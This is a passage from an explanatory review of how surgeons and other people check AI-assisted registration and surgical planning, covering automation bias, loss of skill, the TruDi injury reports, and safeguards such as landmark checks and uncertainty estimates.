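| Readily enough to catch 95% of wrong alignments | 19 | 1 | 636 |
| At the lowest expected cost, if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection | 18 | 2 | 464 |

Even the best policy rejects almost half of the good alignments. This might be tolerable if a rejection only meant taking another X-ray or restarting the software from a different position, but it would be much harder to accept if it meant scanning the patient again. People would need better evidence than this one overlay to both accept fewer wrong alignments and reject fewer good ones.

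### Can a second opinion from software help?

Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, tried to provide better evidence by also training a neural network to judge the alignment. They used real and simulated X-rays of five cadaver pelvises and ran registration software 100 times for each X-ray, from different starting positions. They counted an alignment as acceptable if its average target registration error at known landmarks was below 2 mm. To test the network on unfamiliar anatomy, they trained it on four pelvises and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each pelvis.

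The network judged 76% of the alignments correctly. Its answers fell into four categories:

| The alignment was | The network said | Share of all test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Accept | 22.6% |
| Unacceptable | Reject | 53.4% |
| Unacceptable | Accept | 18.8% |
| Acceptable | Reject | 5.1% |

The paper labels these categories only as true and false positives and negatives. "Positive" must mean an acceptable alignment, because positives make up only 27.7% of the cases and the researchers say most alignments in their data were unacceptable. The network therefore accepted about 26% of the unacceptable alignments, which is the mistake a person most needs to catch.

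Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 alignments in each of three conditions: unaided, with the network's verdict, and with its verdict and an explanation. The explanation included a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the network, and showed whether the network was certain, using a method called conformal prediction. This method rules out a verdict only if that verdict fits the network's output worse than the right verdict did in most earlier cases. The network counts as certain if the method rules out one of the two verdicts, and uncertain if it rules out neither. The researchers set the method so that it should keep the right verdict in 90% of all cases, but the network could still be certain and wrong about more than 10% of the bad alignments.

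To see how people handled the network's mistakes, the researchers chose equal numbers of alignments from the four categories, so the network was wrong on half of them. They then calculated a weighted accuracy to estimate how people would have done on the whole test set. For each category, they multiplied the share of alignments that people judged correctly by that category's share of the test set, then added up the four results. Someone who always agreed with the network would be right on half of the chosen alignments but would have a weighted accuracy of 76%.

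| | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People unaided | 54.7% |
| People with the network's verdict | about 71% |
| People with the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| The network alone | 76% |
| Rejecting every alignment (calculated from the shares above) | 72.2% |

People with the network's help did worse than if they had agreed with it every time, and no better than if they had rejected everything. Weighted accuracy therefore can't show whether a person adds anything as a check on the software. The results on the network's mistakes matter more for that question. Cho and colleagues report that people usually did well when the network was right but often failed to override it when it was wrong. The explanations helped a little with some of the network's mistakes, but people who had them did not consistently do better on these cases than people with no help.

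The participants followed the wrong verdict even though they had the X-ray and the overlay in front of them, which looks like automation bias. But they may have found these alignments hard to judge even without the verdict. The network and a person can both misjudge the same image, for instance when the error is only slightly above 2 mm. To show that the verdict misled people, researchers would need to find that participants judged the same alignments better without it.

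The study had five participants, far too few to settle these questions. If each person judged three alignments from every category, the group gave 15 answers per category in each condition. One answer about a bad alignment that the network had rejected would then change the weighted accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, more than the difference between the conditions with and without explanations. The study therefore provides no evidence that explanations made people less accurate. The improvement over unaided judgement was larger, at about 16 points, but chance could shift the unaided figure by up to 15 points in either direction. A study this small can reveal a problem worth investigating, such as people's failure to override the network, but can't measure how common it is.

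*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), a revised version, again reports in its abstract that the network alone was the most accurate. People had a lower workload with the network's help, and explanations helped them understand its output. Explanations modestly increased trust in the earlier version, but the revised version found no significant difference. People who understand the output better may therefore still rely on it just as much, including when it is wrong.

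According to the revised abstract, people working with the network also had better sensitivity and specificity than either alone. This is hard to reconcile with the network's higher accuracy. On any one set of alignments, accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so better results on both must also mean higher accuracy. The comparison with the network probably mixes results from different sets of cases, perhaps the full test set for the network and a balanced selection for people.

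### From the test to the operating room

Few of the people in these experiments were surgeons. The volunteers in *Feeling the Stakes* were 24 years old on average, and those in the eye-tracking study had a background in medical imaging or image processing. *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions* (Condino, Cutolo and colleagues, 2023), an Italian experiment, included 12 doctors (facial surgeons, neurosurgeons and dentists) alongside 24 engineers and physicists. They judged 114 still images from an operation on the upper jaw, guided by an augmented reality headset. Each image showed a virtual model of the front teeth, the edges of the gums or the patient's orthodontic brackets, drawn over the real ones. The researchers had shifted or rotated most of the models by known amounts. They classed shifts of 1 mm or more as harmful, along with rotations that moved the model's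 edge at least that far.

Condino and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of harmful errors that people caught. Median sensitivity was 79.2% with the brackets and 60.4% with the teeth. Median specificity was low for both, at 57.1% with the brackets and 64.3% with the teeth, so people rejected more than a third of the acceptable alignments. These medians correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 for the brackets and 0.6 for the teeth. The researchers suggest that the solid model of the teeth hid more of the real teeth, making people more willing to believe the alignment was right. Experience with augmented reality made no significant difference.

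People caught nearly all the errors when the model rotated within the plane of the picture, but only about half when it tilted as a head does in nodding. Among shifts, those towards or away from the camera were the hardest to see, much like depth errors in a single X-ray. Surgeons can look from another direction, but the participants had to judge each still image without a second view.

People may also find it easier to compare two alignments than to judge one on its own. In *Improving automatic cerebral 3D-2D CTA-DSA registration*, a radiologist who specialises in procedures on the brain's blood vessels compared 42 pairs of alignments without knowing which method had produced them. The ratings showed a statistically significant difference between one of the automatic methods and manual alignment, even though all the automatic alignments had already counted as successful. This was only one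 expert, but the result suggests that specialists can see quite small differences when they view alignments side by side. During an operation, the surgeon usually sees only one alignment and has to decide whether it is good enough.

The results also depend on how large an error counts as a wrong alignment. The study of AI assistance used a limit of 2 mm, while the accuracy that spinal screws require ranges from 0 to 3.8 mm, depending on the vertebra. People will do badly on a test with many errors just above or below the limit, and much better if the wrong alignments are off by a centimetre. A d′ of 1.3 therefore applies only to a particular mix of errors, and surgeons would not necessarily miss 30% of the wrong alignments in their own operating rooms.

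Surgeons might do better during an operation than these experiments suggest, because they know the anatomy and can touch a landmark with the pointer, feel the bone or take another X-ray. They might also do worse, because they have to operate at the same time and usually expect the alignment to be right. People also miss more errors when errors are rare, and errors are much rarer in surgery than in these experiments, where they appeared in 63% of the images in the Italian study and half of those in the study of AI assistance.

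The additional cues help only if surgeons use them. Condino and colleagues recommend touching at least three landmarks that are not in a line, and repeating this during the operation. They say that surgeons usually touch just one, immediately after registration, but they give no data. Most surgeons in the German survey said they also check later in long operations.

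## What changes when a learned model makes the plan or the alignment?

A pointer check can show that an instrument is where the screen shows it, but not that the planned position is a good one. In their editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026), Vaishya and Vaish distinguish navigation, which shows where an implant is, from AI systems, which may also propose where it should go. To review such a proposal, surgeons need their own idea of a good plan.

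### What the software proposes and what the surgeon approves

Learned planning systems usually label the anatomy in a scan, then propose an implant or path that fits the labelled bone. Medtronic's Stealth AXiS does this for spinal screws and leaves the final plan to the surgeon.

AIJOINT, a Chinese program for hip replacement, makes more of the decisions. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one surgeon used it. A neural network outlines the pelvis and thighbone in a CT scan. The software then proposes the size and tilt of the cup that replaces the hip socket, the centre of the new joint, the size and alignment of the stem that goes into the thighbone, and a target leg length. The surgeon reviews the outlines and the plan, and can refine them by hand.

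Smith+Nephew's TESSA, which the FDA authorised in July 2026, is for arthroscopy, in which surgeons work inside a joint through small cuts, using a camera. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports that cloud-based software turns an MRI or CT scan into a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy, and that the system lays this model over the live video. The surgeon can therefore compare the model with the real joint during the operation, although Dixon's experiment suggests that an overlay can also distract from unexpected findings.

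There is reasonable evidence that learned planning helps. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten chest surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without an AI-made three-dimensional model of the lung. With the model, they made 41% fewer errors in identifying unusual anatomy and planned 25% faster. In another study, of one type of lung operation, surgeons performed the operation they had planned in 97.3% of cases with AI models and 80.0% with ordinary CT images, but patients did about equally well.

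### How a learned plan goes wrong

A learned model can produce a normal-looking result for anatomy that was absent from its training data. Suppose a network labels each point in a scan as one of five lumbar vertebrae or the sacrum. It typically calculates a score for each label, scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and picks the highest. If a patient has six lumbar vertebrae, one of them has no correct label, but the network still gives it one of the available labels. On the screen, that vertebra has the same clean outline as the others.

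Developers can add a warning for unfamiliar scans, but few publications describe one. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, reviewed 172 publications on AI for joint replacement and could confirm that only five dealt with uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs. Training data also tend to lack unusual patients. *Enhancing gait therapy with artificial intelligence*, an editorial that summarises a review of hip planning, notes that the training scans include few repeat operations or badly damaged hip sockets.

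Networks that align images can also give a plausible answer when they should give none. Conventional 2D/3D registration software searches for the position in which the scan best matches the X-ray, so it ends with a score for the match. A network that estimates the position directly doesn't need to calculate one. Unless the developers add a separate check, the surgeon can judge the alignment only by looking at the overlay, which people find difficult.

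A flaw in a model can also affect many patients, whereas a knocked reference frame puts one patient at risk. If a planning program mishandles an anatomical variant found in 1% of patients, and surgeons use it for 20,000 operations a year, about 200 patients a year will get plans with the same flaw. A hospital that performs 50 of these operations a year will see about one such plan every two years, so its surgeons are unlikely to notice a pattern. Once someone finds the flaw, though, a single update can correct it everywhere.

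Software that doesn't learn from data can also repeat itself in this way. *Agreement Between Automated Pedicle Screw Planning and Surgeon-Selected Implant Dimensions* (Herkner, Hans and colleagues, 2026) studied a Brainlab program that plans screws by fitting a standard atlas of the spine to the patient's scan. Across 351 pairs of screws, its proposed screws averaged 0.75 mm thinner than the ones surgeons implanted. This may reflect a cautious design, since thinner screws are less likely to break through the pedicle wall, though thicker ones can hold better.

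Updates create another problem, because surgeons adapt to the software they know. A surgeon who has learned that a program proposes thin screws may routinely choose the next size up. If an update corrects the tendency, the same habit will lead to screws that are too thick, even though the screen looks the same. AIJOINT remained at version 1.0 throughout Lu and colleagues' study, and the networks in Stealth AXiS don't keep learning after installation, so surgeons can at least expect stable behaviour between updates. But a test of one version may not predict well how the next will perform. Among 150 publications in which Yapıcı could assess how the model had been tested, only 27 reported a strict test of a fixed version on outside data, and 12 of those tested the same commercial planning program.

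Many plans have no single right answer, unlike a registration, which is either close to the patient's true position or not, even if nobody can measure the difference. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 settings for the size, position and angle of the two main components of a knee replacement. Surgeons follow three main approaches to aligning the knee and don't agree on which is best. When a plan looks odd, a surgeon may therefore struggle to tell an error from a different preference.

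Lambrechts and colleagues dealt with this disagreement by training separate models for each of 39 surgeons, using that surgeon's earlier plans. This makes the proposals more acceptable but the surgeon's review less independent. If a surgeon has always placed one component slightly too far to the side, the model will learn to do the same, and the surgeon will probably find the result familiar.

### A bone spur mistaken for a landmark

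An invented case shows how a wrong label can pass through an otherwise accurate robotic operation. A patient with severe arthritis needs a new knee. The software sets the rotation of the thighbone component using a line between the bony bumps on each side of the lower thighbone, which are 80 mm apart. Arthritis has produced a spur near one of the bumps. The network labels the spur as the bump, which puts that end of the line 4 mm too far back. This turns the line, and the planned implant with it, by arctan(4/80), or about 2.9°.

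On the screen, the implant covers the bone well and lies parallel to the line, so the surgeon approves the plan. The robot then carries out the plan precisely, including its error. In *Real-World Outcomes of Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty*, measurements during surgery matched the plan closely, especially for rotation and the depth of the cuts.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
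| Looking at the planned implant | Implant with the labelled landmarks | Looks right |
| Touching the bone to test registration | Patient's bone with the scan | Good match, because the scan shows the bone correctly |
| Measuring the cuts | Cuts with the plan | Good match |
| Looking for the bump in the original scan | Label with the anatomy | Reveals the error |
| Testing the ligaments with the knee bent | Implant position with the patient's soft tissue | One side is too tight |

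The last check works because the two rounded surfaces at the back of the implant are about 50 mm apart, so rotating the implant by 2.9° makes the space on one side about 2.5 mm tighter than on the other. However, a tight ligament can produce the same difference, so a surgeon who trusts the plan may loosen a healthy ligament to compensate for a badly rotated implant.

A study that only compared the cuts with the plan would count this operation as a success. Research on spinal screws has a similar limitation. In *Accuracy of Robot-Assisted Pedicle Screw Placement*, 449 of 455 screws (98.7%) were acceptable on the Gertzbein–Robbins scale. The scale grades whether a screw stays inside the pedicle, so a perfectly centred screw in the wrong vertebra would still be graded A.

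### How often do surgeons change the plan?

Lambrechts and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 knee replacements in which surgeons changed 91.1% of the manufacturer's default plans. In their own data on 5,409 operations, surgeons made an average of 7.13 corrections to the default plan, counting each step of 0.5 mm, 0.5° or one implant size as one correction. The learned plans would have needed an average of 3.76. They also had the right size for the thighbone component in 82.2% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the default plans.

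The surgeons never saw the learned plans. The researchers, some of whom worked for the planning software company Materialise, calculated how far each learned plan was from the plan the surgeon had approved after correcting the default. If a surgeon overlooked a poor setting in the default, that setting would count as correct in the comparison, and the model would learn to repeat it. The study therefore shows that the model predicts surgeons' approved plans well, but not that its plans are better for patients.

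In spine surgery, Herkner and colleagues saved each automated plan before the surgeon changed it. At least half of the implanted screw pairs differed from the plan by 1 mm or more in diameter, and at least half differed by 5 mm or more in length. The length figures may overstate the disagreement, because when the software proposed different lengths for the left and right screws, the researchers used the longer one. No patient needed a screw revised, and scans of 102 of the 103 patients showed only one screw through a pedicle wall.

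The hip surgeon in Lu and colleagues' study accepted every one of the 95 AI plans without modification, although all the patients had abnormal hips. A modification rate of zero could mean that the plans were excellent or that the review was superficial. To see why the rate alone can't settle this, let b be the share of plans that are bad, c the share of bad plans that the surgeon changes, and g the share of good plans that the surgeon changes anyway, for example out of preference. Then

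share of plans changed = b × c + (1 − b) × g

A hospital's records contain only the left-hand side. Each row below describes 1,000 plans, of which the surgeon changes 20.

| | Bad plans | Bad plans changed | Good plans changed | Bad plans used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful review | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, weak review | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good software, changes only from preference | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

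All three hospitals would report a modification rate of 2%. A high rate is just as ambiguous, since surgeons may change nearly every knee plan out of preference and still overlook a misplaced landmark.

Judging by Lu and colleagues' percentages, the hip surgeon later implanted a different cup size from the planned one in 36 of the 95 hips, and in 15 of those, the sizes differed by more than one. The surgeon evidently made these corrections at the operating table, where the feel and fit of the bone provide new evidence, rather than following the plans blindly. No patient needed a repeat operation within two years. *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning*, a meta-analysis, cites other studies in which the match between planned and implanted cup sizes ranged from 66.7% to 94%.

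Corrections during surgery are a useful safeguard for implant size, because a cup that is too large or too small won't fit properly. They help less with a screw path, since the surgeon may not feel that the path is wrong until the drill has gone through the bone.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice can measure how often people catch an error, which modification rates cannot. The best known is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. With errors this frequent, the radiologists had plenty of opportunity to learn to be careful. A more reliable aid would have given them less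 reason to check, so the experiment may understate the problem.

More recent work supports this. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained in the strengths and limits of AI. Vaishya and Vaish cite a 2026 experiment by Kücking and colleagues, in which correct recommendations improved clinicians' accuracy and incorrect ones reduced it.

Of these experiments, the one closest to orthopaedic surgery concerns tears of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. Leivaditis and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess 200 cases with and without AI. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

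In 1,000 judgements, these figures correspond to about 128 errors without AI and 36 with it. About 16 of the 36 came from automation bias. The AI prevented far more errors than it caused, so refusing to use it would have been a mistake. But the 16 errors matter, particularly if they cluster in patients with the same unusual anatomy. Hiding the outputs most likely to mislead would reduce automation bias by an estimated 41.7%, or about seven of the 16 errors.

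In another study that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, heart surgeons rated five large language models' answers to 15 complex surgical cases, and could revise their ratings after seeing experts' answers. The surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% in the other direction. The researchers concluded that the main problem was the surgeons' tendency to accept plausible but wrong reasoning. However, some surgeons may simply have deferred to the experts, in which case they had missed fewer errors than the revisions suggest.

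People may find a consistent flaw in an aid especially hard to notice when the aid is right about everything else. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples with the help of a fictitious AI. The AI was right about 50 samples but wrong about the other 10, which all had one particular mix of dark and light cells. Participants could see the evidence in each sample, yet they adopted the AI's error. A planning model that fails on one type of spine could mislead surgeons in the same way, since its overall record would give them good reason to trust it.

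None of these experiments had surgeons review a faulty implant or screw plan. The studies of diagnosis show that wrong advice can override a clinician's judgement, but they don't show how often surgeons would approve a dangerous path. Surgeons have more time to review a plan than to judge an X-ray during an operation, and they can look at the original scan. But a poor plan may look like an acceptable alternative, whereas a diagnosis is usually either right or wrong.

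### Lost skill and failure to monitor

In August 2025, a Polish study raised the related concern that doctors who work with AI may become worse at working without it. The doctors were performing colonoscopies, in which they examine the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a green box around suspicious areas. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, reports that the study covered 1,443 patients and that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The article describes 28.4% as the rate with AI, but both figures come from unassisted examinations, as Sánchez explains. The 28.4% was the rate before the doctors started using AI routinely.

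The AI helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. The Polish result suggests a drawback that appears only when the AI is off.

This decline in unaided performance differs from complacency, because the doctors in the second set of examinations had no aid to check. If complacency were the only problem, switching off the AI should have brought their performance back to its earlier level. A doctor whose unaided skill is intact can still miss an adenoma by relying on the green box. Practice without the aid could restore a lost skill, but it wouldn't necessarily make doctors check the aid more often.

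Surgeons who lose skill would also review plans less well. Vaishya and Vaish worry most about trainees, who could become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

The colonoscopy study is weak evidence for a lasting loss of skill. It compared two periods without randomising anyone, so differences between the patients or other changes at the clinics could explain part of the decline. Marcin Romańczyk, who led it, suspects that doctors had become used to looking for the green box, but his team had not expected the result and collected no data on its cause. A habit like that might disappear after a few days of unaided work. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) calls it plausible, but not yet established, that AI erodes heart surgeons' manual skills.

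### The TruDi reports

The most widely discussed case of alleged harm from AI in surgical guidance involves the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations. In 2021, its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. The new feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation that appeared in Tuoi Tre News, counted the unconfirmed reports that the FDA received before and after the change.

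| | Before machine learning (about three years) | After (late 2021 to late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 malfunctions and 1 injury | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events |
| People reportedly injured | 1 | At least 10 |

Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one case, cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

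Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon during an operation in June 2022, and that he injured a carotid artery, a main vessel supplying the brain. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near it. Donna Fernihough had a stroke after an operation by the same surgeon in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it, even though the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. The surgeon was a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order keeps some of the records confidential.

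Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026, and no outcome appears to have been made public since.

Reports rose from about three a year to about 25. But, as with the reports on hip robots, nobody knows how many operations were performed, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and reported problems three times as readily, the number of reports would rise ninefold even if the device were no less safe than before. Nobody has published the figures needed to confirm or rule out this explanation.

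The type of error also doesn't establish whether AI was the cause. TruDi already used registration and tracking to show an instrument's position before 2021, while the advertised AI feature labels anatomy and plans a path. The new software could have interfered with the older functions, and the lawsuits allege that it made the system less reliable. But a poor registration or a displaced tracker could produce the same error without any AI. To determine the cause, investigators would need the system's logs, the registration data and a record of whether the AI feature was in use.

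Some later coverage omits this uncertainty. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* describes the reports as relating to the device's AI, but Reuters reported only that they arrived after the company added it. Ralph's lawyer says the surgeon was unaware of the artery. If so, the cause could have been a wrong display, too much trust in a correct one, or disorientation.

### Recalls of AI devices

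Recall data are broader but less detailed. In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that they had linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. According to Tuoi Tre News, that is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The researchers suggest that the FDA's process may overlook early failures of AI devices.

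Reuters found 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list. These figures cover medical AI in general, most of which is unrelated to surgery, and a device that contains AI can fail for other reasons. Of the 1,401 reports, at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One of these said that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, assigned fetal structures to the wrong body parts. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

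A surgeon who corrects a poor screw plan may carry on without reporting it, unlike the person who reported Sonio Detect, so a planning model could have a recurring flaw for years before it is recalled.

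## What helps a surgical team catch a guidance error?

A safeguard can reveal an error only if it uses evidence that the error has not distorted. It also has to catch enough errors to justify the time, radiation and needless interruptions it adds. Many publications describe a safeguard in detail but don't report how many errors it caught, so the evidence for most safeguards is indirect.

### Checks that share the error

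In *Robotics in Spine Surgery*, Farber, Pacult and colleagues (2021) describe how their hospital uses ExcelsiusGPS, a robot for placing spinal screws. Once a screw is in place, the software notifies the surgeon that the screw's position is correct. Like the visual cue for a screw that leaves the planned path, this message presumably depends on the registration, so it would still appear if the registration were 4 mm off. The CT scan that the surgeons usually take afterwards would reveal the error.

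Touching a known landmark doesn't share this weakness. The pin check in *Real-Time navigation calibration for pedicle screw placement in neurofibromatosis Type 1–associated scoliosis* is part of a routine that also specifies what to do if the check fails:

1. The surgeon fixes the reference frame to the pelvis and takes a three-dimensional scan, which the software registers automatically.
2. The surgeon pushes a thin pin into the bony ridge of the vertebra that will receive the screw.
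3. The surgeon compares the pin's position and direction, measured with a tracked probe, with the corresponding point on the screen.
4. If they agree within 2 mm and 5 degrees, the surgeon corrects the planned path for the remaining deviation and continues.
5. If either limit is exceeded, the team rechecks the frame, the camera's view and the registration of the instruments, and repeats the scan if necessary.
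6. After making the hole, the surgeon feels its walls with a ball-tipped probe before inserting the screw.

The study compares 33 patients whose surgeon used the pin with 30 whose surgeon used ordinary navigation. It divides each group's breaches by the other group's number of screws, so the published breach rates are too high for the pin group and too low for the ordinary navigation group. With the right totals, and counting even the smallest breaches, the pin group had 99 breaches for 644 screws (15%) and the ordinary navigation group had 295 for 584 (51%).

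That is a large difference, but it doesn't show how many registration errors the pin revealed. The study was retrospective, one surgeon did all the operations, and the paper gives no count of failed checks. Operations took 354 minutes on average with the pin and 320 without it. The paper reports this difference as non-significant, which is hard to reconcile with the small reported variation within each group (about 10 minutes). The check may therefore take longer than the paper suggests.

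The timing of a landmark check matters as much as its precision. *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement* cites errors of 2 to 6 mm from movement after the scan, even when the initial registration was accurate. Pedicles in the middle of the neck are only about 4 to 5.5 mm wide, so a surgeon who has just pushed hard on the spine has good reason to touch a landmark on the next vertebra again before drilling it.

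Landmarks also have to be recorded early. *Application of augmented reality and surgical robotic navigation* explains that surgeons can restore lost accuracy by returning to a previously recorded positioning nail, but can't recover accuracy lost before they recorded it. Suppose the frame slips by 3 mm during the skin incision and the surgeon then records the nail. The recorded position already includes the slip, so the nail will match at every later check. A marker visible in the registration scan avoids this problem. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* describes placing metal screws as markers at both ends of the exposed spine before the scan. It also cites a study in which screw placement was less accurate farther from the frame, which is a good reason to have a marker at the far end.

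### New images and nerve signals

The team can use a new scan to register again, which corrects for a displaced frame or a moved vertebra. The surgeon can also put a thin wire in the drilled hole and scan to see where it lies in the bone. This check doesn't depend on the navigation, and it comes before the screw widens the hole.

Scans take time and involve radiation. In *Minimally Invasive, CT Neuronavigated Posterolateral Pedicle Screw Placement in Upper Cervical Spine*, surgeons took a median of three scans per operation. They consider the dose worthwhile because a misplaced screw near the skull can be catastrophic. In *Pedicle screw accuracy assessment in ExcelsiusGPS® robotic spine surgery*, surgeons took two scans per patient early in their series to measure accuracy, but stopped doing so routinely because of the time required. Two ordinary X-rays from different directions are quicker,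 but the surgeon then has to judge depth from flat images.

Nerve monitoring doesn't depend on the images or the registration. In the scoliosis study with the pin, the team stimulated the nervous system throughout the operation and recorded the responses. The team treated a fall of more than 50% in the strength of the motor signals, or a delay of more than 10% in the sensory signals, as an alarm. These signals can reveal harm to the spinal cord even when every image looks right. But they can't reveal a screw directed at the aorta, and by the time they change, an instrument may already be pressing on a nerve. Anaesthetic drugs and low blood pressure can also weaken the signals. Both groups of patients had the monitoring, and the paper doesn't report how often it raised an alarm, so the study can't show whether monitoring caught any misplaced screws.

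### What software can check by itself

Software can detect a displaced reference frame if it can compare the frame with something else. Farber and colleagues attach the frame to one side of the pelvis and a separate surveillance marker to the other. As long as both stay fixed to the bone, the distance and direction between them stay the same. If the frame turns by 1°, a marker 100 mm from the axis of rotation appears to shift by 1.7 mm. A camera can measure a shift of that size continuously, whereas a surgeon has to stop and touch a landmark to check. According to *Initial Intraoperative Experience with Robotic-Assisted Pedicle Screw Placement with Cirq® Robotic Alignment*, ExcelsiusGPS immediately displays a warning when the frame moves or the drill skids.

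The surveillance marker helps catch only one kind of error, so it can't replace the other checks. For example, if a vertebra moves while the pelvis stays still, the two markers keep their positions relative to each other, and the surveillance marker doesn't reveal the movement.

| Error | Touching a landmark on the target vertebra | Surveillance marker | Scan with a wire in the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
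| Poor registration from the start | Yes, if the gap is large enough to see | No | Yes |
| Frame turned after registration | Yes, if the landmark is far from the clamp | Yes | Yes |
| Target vertebra moved after the scan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bent tool | Only if the surgeon uses that tool for the check | No | Yes |
| Drill skidded | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong vertebra | Not reliably, because neighbours look alike | No | Yes, if the scan includes a fixed point to count from |
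| Poor plan | No | No | Only if someone judges the path afresh |

Software can also check for physically impossible positions. *Automatic correction of registration errors in surgical navigation systems* (Wittmann, Wenger and colleagues, 2011) describes a program for operations on the face, ears, nose and throat that checks whether the instrument on the screen passes through hard bone. An instrument in an open cavity can't pass through bone, so if it appears to, the registration must be wrong. The program then adds a pair of reference points at that spot and registers again. When the researchers deliberately misplaced some of the original points, the program improved the registration every time. It needs no extra scan, but it can only detect errors that show the instrument inside bone, not those that show it in open space. The method also seems less suited to spinal screws, because a drill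 is supposed to enter the bone.

### Does displayed uncertainty reveal actual error?

Some registration software estimates the uncertainty of its results, which a display could show as a coloured map over the anatomy. Surgeons could then rely on the guidance where uncertainty is low and look for other evidence where it is high. This works only if the estimated uncertainty is higher where the error is larger.

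Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2019), in *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?*, tested this assumption for brain surgery, where the tissue shifts and deforms as the surgeon removes a tumour. Their software matched features in ultrasound scans from before and during surgery, then estimated how the tissue between those features had moved. For 23 pairs of scans, they compared the estimated uncertainty with the actual error at landmarks the software had not used.

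Luo and colleagues measured the relationship between uncertainty and error with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the most uncertain landmarks are always the least accurate and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.29 for landmarks that people marked and 0.40 for landmarks that software found. It was consistently low when they compared small regions instead of single points. They concluded that it may not be feasible to use this kind of uncertainty in practice.

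They suspect the explanation lies in how the method calculates uncertainty. It always rates a point far from any matched feature as uncertain, even if the tissue there has barely moved, but a point next to a wrongly matched feature may look certain. A surgeon who followed the map would therefore distrust some accurate guidance and trust some that was wrong.

More recent work on X-rays of broken pelvises suggests a better signal. *When can multi-fragment 2D/3D registration be trusted?* (Xiang, 2026) describes software that aligns each bone fragment in a CT scan with the X-rays taken so far and calculates a limit that the fragment's alignment error should stay below 95% of the time. In simulated X-rays of 60 fractures, the error stayed below the limit for only 83% of the fragments that the software had not already flagged. From the second X-ray on, 14% of the alignments were wrong by more than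 5 mm, and about a third of these had a limit of 2 mm or less.

A wrong alignment can have such a tight limit because the software moves the fragment only until the calculated X-ray matches the real one better than at any nearby position. The limit depends on how quickly the match worsens around that position. A fragment may fit well in two places, and the match can worsen just as quickly around the wrong one.

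Another X-ray from a different angle usually breaks the false match, which makes the fragment's estimated position jump. Xiang found that, among fragments with tight limits, the size of this jump separated bad alignments from good ones better than the limit did. In a randomly chosen pair of one bad and one good alignment, the bad one has the larger jump 94% of the time and the larger limit 81% of the time.

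Xiang then added a rule that the software may declare an alignment accurate to 2 mm only if the latest X-ray changed no fragment's estimated position by more than that fragment's limit. The share of false declarations fell from 23% to 6%. Correct declarations fell only from 362 to 345, which implies that false ones fell from about 108 to about 22. Simply waiting for more X-rays did not have this effect.

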